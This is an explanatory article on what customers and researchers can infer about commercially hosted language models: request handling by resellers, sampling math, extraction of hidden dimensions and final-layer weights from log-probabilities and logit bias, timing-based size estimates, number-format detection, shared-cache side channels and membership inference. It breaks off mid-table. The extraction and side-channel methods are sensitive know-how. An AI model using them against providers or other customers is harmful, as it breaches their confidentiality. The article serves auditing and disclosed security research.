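# What outsiders can and cannot learn about AI models sold through commercial APIs

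## How a hosted model is reached and what its interface returns

Most of the strongest AI language models are available only as a service. A company trains a model, keeps its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) on its own servers, and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive replies. Customers pay by the amount of text they send and receive, and they never get a copy of the model. Outsiders who want to know its size, its training data, or whether it is the model advertised have to work that out from the replies or take the seller's word.

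Up to three companies can be involved in producing one reply. The developer trained the model, the host runs it on its servers, and a reseller passes requests on. One company may fill more than one of these roles, and "provider" usually means whichever of them the customer deals with. Anthropic, for instance, both develops and hosts Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers can also reach that model through two Amazon services, through Microsoft Foundry, and through Google Cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. An endpoint is an address at which one host offers one named model. Endpoints for the same model can differ. For example, an older tool for operating a computer still works with Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock but returns an error on every other platform.

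### From the customer's program to the model

A shop might use a hosted model to sort complaints. For each complaint, the shop's program sends a request containing the model's name, the complaint, some settings, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions such as "sort this into billing, delivery or other". If the request goes through a reseller and then a host before reaching the model, each company can add to it or change it.

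The system prompt is the easiest part of a request for a reseller to add to. According to *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference for its main API, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. A reseller that adds its own text at that level can steer the answer without its customer's knowledge. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt that began "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". This made asking the models who they were a much less reliable way to identify them, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt and named their real developer.

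Intermediaries also change settings on the way to the model, often for compatibility. The gateway run by the cloud company Vercel converts between two ways of setting how much a model reasons, effort levels and token budgets, depending on which the target model accepts. The reseller OpenRouter ignored one such effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, when it began to translate it. The same request could therefore have produced different amounts of reasoning on June 21 and June 23. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also warns that three settings for randomness "will be ignored". Anthropic's own API returns an error for some values of those settings on Claude Fable 5.2, so the customer knows they were rejected.

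The reseller APIYI offers an OpenAI model through several supply lines, including one directly to OpenAI and one through Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to its notes, web search is off on the Azure line but works on the others, so the same model name can come with different abilities. A host may also have a motive to swap the model itself. Cai and colleagues describe a host that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but quietly runs the 70-billion-parameter version to save money on hardware, or sends requests elsewhere when the advertised model is busy.

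Hosts run safety filters around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, on Claude Fable 5.2. When they decline a request, the reply gives "refusal" as its stop reason, along with a category. The customer can arrange in advance for an older Claude model to handle declined requests. OpenAI has a setting that moderates both the input and the output. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, which documents Google's older interface, lists separate reasons for blocking a prompt, including a forbidden term and a suspected jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its rules). If a complaint to the shop contains a threat, a filter may block it before it reaches the model.

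### How the model picks its words

The model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and providers bill by them. To write the next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ gets the probability

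*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the text so far is "The parcel will arrive on" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Log-probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 86.7% | 50.6% |
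| Tuesday | 1 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| Friday | 0 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 1.6% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. "Friday" will come up about once in eleven tries, so a customer who gets "Monday" today and "Friday" tomorrow can't tell from this whether the model has changed.

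The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. Log-probabilities differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits do, so Monday is 1 above Tuesday in both columns. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so someone who has the log-probabilities at temperature 1 can work out the logits except for one unknown constant added to all of them.

Customers of the newest models have mostly lost control of the temperature. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave it out. The preceding model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or none at all, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI rejects the setting for GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM, a maker of gateway software. Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, the reference for the interface that Google now recommends for its Gemini models, lists no temperature setting, but still lists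 a seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeatable. Without a low temperature, a tester can't suppress most of the randomness in the answers and has to compare many replies, when a few might have been enough before.

### Three levels of access

Black-box access lets a person send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets a person inspect the weights and run the model directly. Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Ellis and colleagues call their method black-box, but it needs one log-probability per token, so it is grey-box by these definitions.

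A customer can have two levels of access to the same model at once. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy while also buying access from a host. The host's endpoint remains a black or grey box, but the customer can compare its answers with those of their own copy. Ordinary customers have no such copy of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the closest substitute is the same model from a provider they trust more.

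### What comes back

The shop's program receives a small structured record containing more than the complaint's category, and it can measure how long the reply takes to arrive.

| Item | What it can reveal | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ability, knowledge, style, habits of refusal | Yes for its quality; the customer can't see which added instructions or filters shaped it |
| Model name | Which model the provider reports using | No, only by indirect tests |
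| Token counts | The basis of the bill, the amount of hidden reasoning, signs of added input | Partly: visible text can be recounted with the right software, hidden reasoning can't |
| Log-probabilities, where offered | How the model weighed the alternatives; clues to its size and identity | Only against a reference copy |
| Reasoning summary, where offered | An outline of the steps before the answer | No, because the full text stays hidden |
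| Stop reason | Whether the answer ended normally, hit a length limit or met a filter | Partly: a cut-off is visible, its cause often isn't |
| Response time | Clues to model size, load and hidden work | Yes for the time itself, but not for its cause |

The model name in the record is a label that a server fills in, so it is less reliable than it appears. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, which documents a library for app developers, explains that the version shown is whatever the backend specifies, or "unknown-model-version" if it specifies nothing. In OpenAI's reference, one sample reply is labeled gpt-6-astra, but its text gives the current date as March 9, 2025, long before OpenAI sold a model of that name. Someone evidently updated the label and kept the old reply, an innocent edit that shows the label can be changed without changing the text beside it.

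Another of these samples, for the question "How much wood would a woodchuck chuck?", lists 1,035 output tokens, of which 832 are reasoning, leaving 203 for the answer. A customer with the right tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could recount the 203 but would have to take the 832 on trust. The sample also lists 81 input tokens for a question of seven words. In a live reply, that surplus would be a reason to ask whether somebody had added instructions, but this sample was relabelled, so the original request may just have been longer.

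Customers have to measure response time themselves, because it is the one item the provider doesn't include in the record. Ellis and colleagues use the wait before the first token to estimate how many layers and parameters a model has, and argue that providers can't easily hide this delay. The measured time also includes delays from the network, the reseller and any queue at the host. When OpenAI sends a reply piece by piece, it adds random characters so that the size of each piece reveals less to an eavesdropper, but this doesn't affect the customer's timing.

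The three large developers differ most in what they return beyond the text.

| | OpenAI, Responses API | Anthropic, Messages API | Google, Interactions API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token counts | Input, output, reasoning | Input, output | Input, output, reasoning |
| Log-probabilities | Optional field | No field in the sample reply | No setting for them |
| Reasoning | Optional summary; encrypted text on request | Encrypted blocks; optional summary | Optional summary |
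| How the reply ended | Status, details if incomplete | Stop reason, with a category for refusals | Status |

OpenAI's interface lets a customer request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities, but a particular model may not support this. The GPT-6 Astra samples in the reference don't request log-probabilities. Google's older interface still works and can return them, but The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that new agent features will come only to the newer one. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer LossFunctionary asked about the lack of log-probabilities in the newer interface and got the reply that it was "working as intended".

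In March 2025, seven of eleven providers returned log-probabilities of some kind, according to Cai and colleagues. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues treated a single log-probability per token as the minimum that modern APIs return. Anthropic's interface and Google's new one return less than that, so in practice their customers have only text, token counts and timing as evidence.

### Evidence for the customer, training data for a rival

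An auditor checks a provider by collecting prompts and answers and comparing them with what the advertised model would produce. A rival can copy the model by collecting the same pairs and training its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Richer outputs speed up both jobs. In the parcel example, an auditor with text alone would need about 950 repeated requests to estimate the 66.5% probability of "Monday" to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. A log-probability of −0.41 gives either of them the figure in one request.

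Providers can't reliably tell from a single request whether a customer is using a model or trying to copy it, so their restrictions tend to fall on everyone. The clearest case is the model's reasoning, which helps customers understand why it gave an answer but is also good training material for another model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company returns this text in encrypted form to prevent distillation, which it says is often done on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. A shop trying to find out why the model filed a billing complaint under "delivery" therefore also receives the reasoning in encrypted form.

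## Inferring a model's size and number format from probabilities and timing

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and that Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. A customer who could measure a model's size would have one way to catch a host running a smaller model than advertised. Researchers have found several ways to estimate size from outside, but the estimates get cruder and more expensive as the interface returns less information.

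### A model small enough to copy exactly

Customers could once copy some simple models outright. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to recover a logistic regression with *n* inputs exactly from *n* + 1 suitable queries. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability *p*:

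log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The customer chooses the inputs and sees *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in the *n* weights and the constant *b*. *n* + 1 equations are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a courier sells predictions of whether a parcel will be late, based on its distance and weight. A customer submits the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back 26.9%, 73.1% and 37.8%. The log-odds of these probabilities, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are −1, 1 and −0.5. The first is the intercept, *b*. Subtracting it from the other two gives the coefficients, 2 for distance and 0.5 for weight, so the customer has the whole model after three queries.

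This doesn't work on a language model, because the unknown numbers pass through many layers with nonlinear steps in between, so the equations are no longer linear. Researchers later extracted some small neural networks almost exactly by changing the inputs very slightly and measuring how the output changed. Carlini and colleagues list four obstacles to doing this with a commercial language model. Its inputs are tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. It contains components that the older methods can't handle, it is orders of magnitude larger than anything they have extracted, and its API returns numbers of limited precision.

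### Why the outputs give away the hidden dimension

The last step of a language model is still linear, though. After all its layers, the model has summed up the text so far in a list of *d* numbers, **h**. The length *d* is the hidden dimension, which tends to grow with the size of the model. To get the logits, the model multiplies this list by a table **W** that has one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary:

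**z** = **Wh**

A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while *d* is usually a few thousand. Each prompt therefore produces a very long list of logits that depends on only *d* numbers.

Take a model with five tokens and *d* = 2, in which the rows of **W** are (1, 0) for Monday, (0, 1) for Tuesday, (1, 1) for Wednesday, (1, −1) for Thursday and (2, −1) for Friday. Three prompts give these logits:

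| Prompt | **h**, which outsiders can't see | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

An outsider can see from the five columns of logits alone that row C is twice row A minus row B for every token. The row for any fourth prompt will also be a combination of rows A and B, because every row is built from the same two columns of **W**. However many more prompts the outsider sends, the rows will span only two dimensions, so *d* is 2.

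With thousands of rows, nobody can spot this by eye. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which a table of numbers varies and gives each a size, called its singular value. For the three rows above, the singular values are 9.84, 6.10 and 0, so there are two independent directions. In practice, rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so the researcher looks for a sudden drop in the values. The drop appears only if the number of prompts exceeds *d*.

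APIs return log-probabilities, not logits, but within one prompt the two differ only by a constant. For prompt A the constant is 3.97, and the log-probabilities are −1.97, −2.97, −0.97, −2.97 and −0.97. These constants can add one extra dimension to the count. Subtracting Monday's value, −1.97, from every value in the row removes the constant and leaves 0, −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same row that the logits give after the same step.

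Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models with published dimensions. They found 2,047 for a Pythia model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, and the correct 8,192 for the largest Llama of the time. The one clear miss was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of the published 768. They then discovered that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### The 2024 extractions and what providers changed

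No commercial API returned the full list of logits, even in 2023. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Together these two features were enough. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed all four into the top five next to the token *R* that would normally have come first. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities that came back, then for each of the four tokens

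*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit relative to *R*. Slightly more than *d* tokens per prompt are enough to find *d*. With logits for the full vocabulary, the researchers could also reconstruct **W**, up to an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. They tried the method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
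|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. This is the best-tested result in the field, because later estimates for closed models have no comparable confirmation.

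Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) arrived at the same idea independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The API gave several slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because the copies of the model ran on different hardware. They told the copies apart by the gap between the top two log-probabilities, which biasing other tokens doesn't change.

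The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up. Most open models with that dimension have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 probably used about that many for each token. The argument from powers of two is weak, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and some Llama models have 5,120 or 6,656. The measured range also contains 4,608, which is nine times 512. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, but the dimension of 4,096 and the parameter count are guesses.

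They also showed that recovering another row takes less work once someone has *d* full rows, because some of its logits determine the rest. In the five-token model, suppose a new prompt gives Monday a logit of 3 and Tuesday a logit of 4. The only mixture of A and B that fits is A plus B, so Wednesday must have 7, Thursday −1 and Friday 2. The set of all possible mixtures differs between models, so it can also help identify them.

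A blog post by the team behind the OpenAI extractions, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the team disclosed the attack and how providers responded. The team had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

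This made the attack about ten times more expensive but didn't prevent it, because a customer can use logit bias alone to raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's first choice, and the amount needed reveals the token's logit. According to Ellis and colleagues, most providers have since removed logit bias and now show a log-probability only for the token the model picked, which also took useful controls away from ordinary customers.

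A provider could also leave the features in place and falsify the dimension count. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the final layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise too weak to affect the answers much. This made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

### One log-probability and a stopwatch

In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method for APIs that reveal only one log-probability per token. Without logit bias, a customer learns a token's log-probability only when the model outputs that token. To fill in a table like the one above, the customer has to keep sampling until the same tokens appear under many different prompts.

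Ordinary prompts don't work here because the model produces the same few words again and again. Ellis and colleagues searched for prompts that spread the model's probabilities across as many tokens as possible. The best were nonsense strings of five characters, drawn from sources such as Braille, Hebrew, emoji and mathematical symbols. They used 20,000 of these and sampled each up to a million times, at a temperature of 2 to flatten the probabilities further. They then discarded prompts and tokens with missing entries until they had a complete table. The singular values of such a table decline gradually rather than dropping sharply, so the researchers wrote a procedure to find the bend in the curve. They rounded the result up to a multiple of 128.

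The procedure was tested on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors, of 49% to 64%, were for ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose true dimension is 4,096, the procedure searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077. The sample was too small for the real bend to show. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks.

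The stopwatch is for depth, the number of layers. When a model reads a long prompt, each layer compares every token with the ones before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples this part of the work. Ellis and colleagues sent prompts of different lengths, asked for a single token in reply, and fitted the time *T* to

*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers and *ℓ* the length of the prompt. They got *α* and *β* from models whose architecture they knew. If a known model has 32 layers, and an unknown one with the same hidden dimension on the same hardware slows down 1.5 times as steeply, the unknown model should have 48.

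To get from there to a parameter count, they assumed a design like Llama's. With the typical proportions of that family, and *V* for the size of the vocabulary, the formula comes to about

*P* ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096, this calculation gives 1.05 billion plus 6.98 billion, or 8.03 billion parameters. That matches the model's actual size, as expected, because the proportions came from Llama 3.

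Given the correct hidden dimension, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A real attacker would have to use an estimated hidden dimension. When the test did this for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. Estimates this rough can still distinguish a model with 8 billion parameters from one with 70 billion, but not one with 20 billion from one with 30 billion.

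For models with billions of parameters, Ellis and colleagues needed more than 2×10¹¹ tokens, and typically twice that. The cheapest chat models tested in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cost between $0.05 and $0.25 per million prompt tokens in autumn 2024, so 2×10¹¹ tokens would cost $10,000 to $50,000. At $5 per million, they would cost $1 million. The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. At about 40 tokens per request, the average in the largest runs, 2×10¹¹ tokens would take 5 billion requests. A customer sending 1,000 requests per second would need 58 days, and the provider would very likely notice.

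Ellis and colleagues did not test any closed models. They ran all 32 models themselves, on hardware they controlled, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. Part of the method also doesn't work on the newest commercial APIs, which don't return log-probabilities or don't accept a temperature setting. The timing half requires measuring only response times, but it also uses the hidden dimension obtained from the probability half. Adjusting for a provider's hardware requires timings from other models on the same machines.

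### Reading the number format

With several log-probabilities from the same position, an outsider can sometimes work out the number format in which the model computed its logits. Logits can take only the values that their format can represent, and the gaps between those values differ by format. Near 1, the gaps are about 0.0000001 in the 32-bit format FP32, about 0.008 in the 16-bit format BF16, and 0.125 in a common 8-bit format.

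Subtracting the shared constant shifts all the logits by the same amount, so they no longer match values the number format can represent. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for the shift that moves them back. In one of their examples, the first three log-probabilities are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 turns them into 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594 (the last one rounded here), which are all BF16 values. The search is quick because the first logit must be one of only 65,536 possible BF16 values, and each candidate implies a shift to check against the other 19 logits. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format by accident is about 1 in 10³⁰. However, the method sometimes confuses two 8-bit formats because they are so similar.

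*Precision extraction* reports results from 100 prompts for each commercial model. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models appeared to use BF16, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to use FP32. The BF16 results are stronger evidence because the method defaults to FP32 when no coarser format fits. A provider that rescaled its logits or added a little noise before returning them would also appear to use FP32.

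Customers mostly want to know about quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs more cheaply, sometimes with worse answers. This method reveals only the format of the final logits. A host that stored the weights in 8 bits but computed the logits in 16 would look the same as one that used 16 bits throughout. If the format changed from one month to the next, customers would still have a good reason to ask the host what it had done. However, few customers can run the test on the newest models. Zhang and colleagues write that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return log-probabilities, though OpenAI's reference still lists the option.

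### Estimating size from obscure facts

When an API returns only text, an outsider can still test how much factual knowledge the model has stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes years of asking new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen of them. A model can't work out such names by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Storing them takes parameters, each of which holds roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge.

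Li turned this into a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty and later dropped 89 of them as ambiguous or wrong. Many of the questions ask when some little-known institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's research field, along with a paper, colleague or employer as proof. Li put the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to estimate the size of any closed model from its score.

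| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

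Each range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, and the ranges for the top four models overlap so much that their order is unreliable. The highest estimates are also extrapolations, since the largest open model in the sample is only a third of GPT-5.5's estimated size. Li acknowledges that the method is less precise than estimating size from a model's speed and price, although that approach depends on guesses about the provider's hardware.

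Refusals are a bigger problem, because a model that says "I don't know" gets no credit even if it would have guessed correctly. Based on the scores without reasoning, Claude Opus would have grown from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion in 4.6, then shrunk to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the decline to the later models refusing more often, not to a reduction in size, and treats such estimates as lower bounds. They may not be, because the method can also overestimate. When Li left each open model out of the calculation in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size.

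Reasoning also affects the score. Turning it on raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on this scale corresponds to a model twelve times as large, although the weights were the same. The average gain was only 2.3 points, but someone testing a single closed model can't know whether it is one of the exceptions.

Li's questions are still a better guide to a model's size than ordinary benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of the same size improved by about two points a month, so a high score may just mean that a model is new. Scores on Li's questions showed no clear improvement over time at a given size. For mixture-of-experts models, these scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token, so they complement timing, which mostly reflects the work done per token.

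### What response times revealed about caches

Response times have also exposed information unrelated to a model's size. Many providers use prompt caching, which means they keep the intermediate results from a prompt so that a later prompt with the same beginning takes less computation and its reply starts sooner. If a provider shares its cache among all its customers, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

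Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. They then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the reply. They compared 250 of these response times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44.

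Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. For GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared the cache only within each customer's organization, as its documentation said, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Haiku. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

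The privacy risk was limited. An attacker could check a guess about how somebody's prompt began, but Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and each attempt added the attacker's own guess to the cache. A negative result is also weak evidence that an API doesn't use caching. They found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek openly used caching and reported it in its replies.

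If OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, is a transformer, the standard design for language models, the test also showed that it processes each token using only the text before it, as chat models do. OpenAI had never disclosed this feature of the design. In some other embedding models, the calculation for each token depends on the whole text, so a new ending changes the calculation for the beginning and the provider can't reuse its earlier work. OpenAI's model replied faster when only the ending was new, which indicates that the provider was reusing earlier work. The model still returned a different list of numbers, so the provider wasn't just repeating an old answer.

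When Gu and colleagues sent exactly the same text again, the fast replies also differed from most of the slow ones by about 0.0001 or less in each number. They suspect that OpenAI stored the cached results at lower precision.

Caching would also interfere with NightVision's timing measurements. Ellis and colleagues built their long prompts by repeating a fixed passage and timed each length 100 times. On a commercial API, caching would speed up many of those replies for reasons unrelated to the number of layers. To avoid this, an attacker would have to begin every prompt with different random text.

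### What none of these methods recovers

Only the 2024 method recovered any of a commercial model's weights, and it recovered only the last layer. A single nonlinear step blocks it, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer holds 525 million parameters, about 6.5% of the total. The method recovers this layer only up to the unknown *d* × *d* matrix, so a thief couldn't simply attach the stolen layer to another model.

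Outsiders can at best roughly estimate how many other layers there are and how many weights they contain in total. They can't tell how many experts a mixture-of-experts model has or how it chooses between them. They also can't infer what a model has learned from its size or number format. A developer can retrain a model to refuse different requests or favor different products without changing its hidden dimension, its depth or the format of its logits.

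## Finding out what a model was trained on

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on one of her books may want to know whether the book was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it for a customer, and what else the company used and in what proportions. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce a line of it, and seeing a model reproduce a whole chapter tells an outsider little about the rest of its training data. So far, outsiders have had the clearest results on whether models can reproduce text.

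### Testing whether a text was in the data

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. The researchers trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's predictions differed between records it had trained on and new ones. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely appearing in the data shows that someone was a patient.

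With language models, most tests begin with the likelihood of the text, which is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The usual score is the average log-probability over all *L* tokens:

score(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 20%, 90% and 40%, their logarithms are −0.69, −1.61, −0.11 and −0.92, and the score is the average, −0.83. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so a score closer to zero is evidence that the text was in the training data.

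To interpret the score, the tester has to compare it with the scores of texts known to be outside the training data. With 100 such texts, the tester could set a threshold that only five of them exceed, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. The true positive rate is the share of texts from the training data that exceed the same threshold. Researchers often also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

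Some texts, such as standard contract clauses, are easy for a model to predict even if it wasn't trained on them. A tester can correct for this by subtracting a second model's score for the same text. Ideally, the second model would be the same model trained without the text, but normally only the developer could produce that.

### How dates and style can fake a result

The outside texts have to resemble the inside ones in every way except membership, and researchers have often failed to ensure this. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its inside texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its outside texts from pages about events since the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the two groups can be separated without querying a model. At a 5% false positive rate, looking for dates in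 the text identified 52.3% of the inside texts, and a simple classifier based on which words appear identified 94.7%. The best published method that did query a model had identified 43.2%.

Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight test sets they examined. Even texts written a month apart differed measurably. Research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term tied to a conference deadline that month. A method can therefore do well on these test sets by recognizing old texts. This does not help the novelist find out whether a model was trained on their book, because the book is the same age either way.

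### A test that needs only text

The newest commercial APIs rarely return the log-probabilities that most of these tests need. Niu, Ge and Huang get around this by repeatedly asking the model for the next word (*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, September 2026). To test a 32-word snippet, they show the model the beginning and ask ten times for the word that follows, then add the real word and repeat this until the end of the snippet. They use the share of replies that match the real word as an estimate of its probability.

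Ten replies give only a crude estimate, so words with a similar meaning count as partial matches. A reply whose similarity to the real word is *c*, where 1 means identical, counts as exp((*c* − 1)/0.1) of a match. Suppose four replies match exactly, two have a similarity of 0.8 and the other four are unrelated. The estimated probability is then (4 + 2 × 0.135)/10, or about 43%.

They do all this three times: with the snippet alone, with seven snippets from outside the data placed in front of it, and with seven from inside. Outside text in front tends to lower the likelihood of a snippet more if the model trained on it. The final score is

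*S* = (*L*ₒᵤₜ − *L*ᵢₙ) / *L*₀

where the three terms are the average log-probabilities after outside text, after inside text and alone. A snippet with values of −2.6, −1.8 and −2.0 scores 0.4, while one with −2.6, −2.4 and −2.5 scores only 0.08 and looks less like training data.

Niu and colleagues tried this test on three commercial models and, on average, identified 42.0% of the texts that were in the training data, at a 5% false positive rate. The chance that a positive result is correct depends on what share of the tested texts were in the data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the data. At the average rate, the test would correctly flag 42 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. Only 42 of the 87 positive results, or 48%, would be correct. Of the 913 texts that tested negative, 58 would have been in the data.

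| Model | True positives at 5% false positives | Positives that are right if 1% of texts were in the data | If 10% were | If 50% were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.1% | 4% | 33% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 7% | 45% | 88% |
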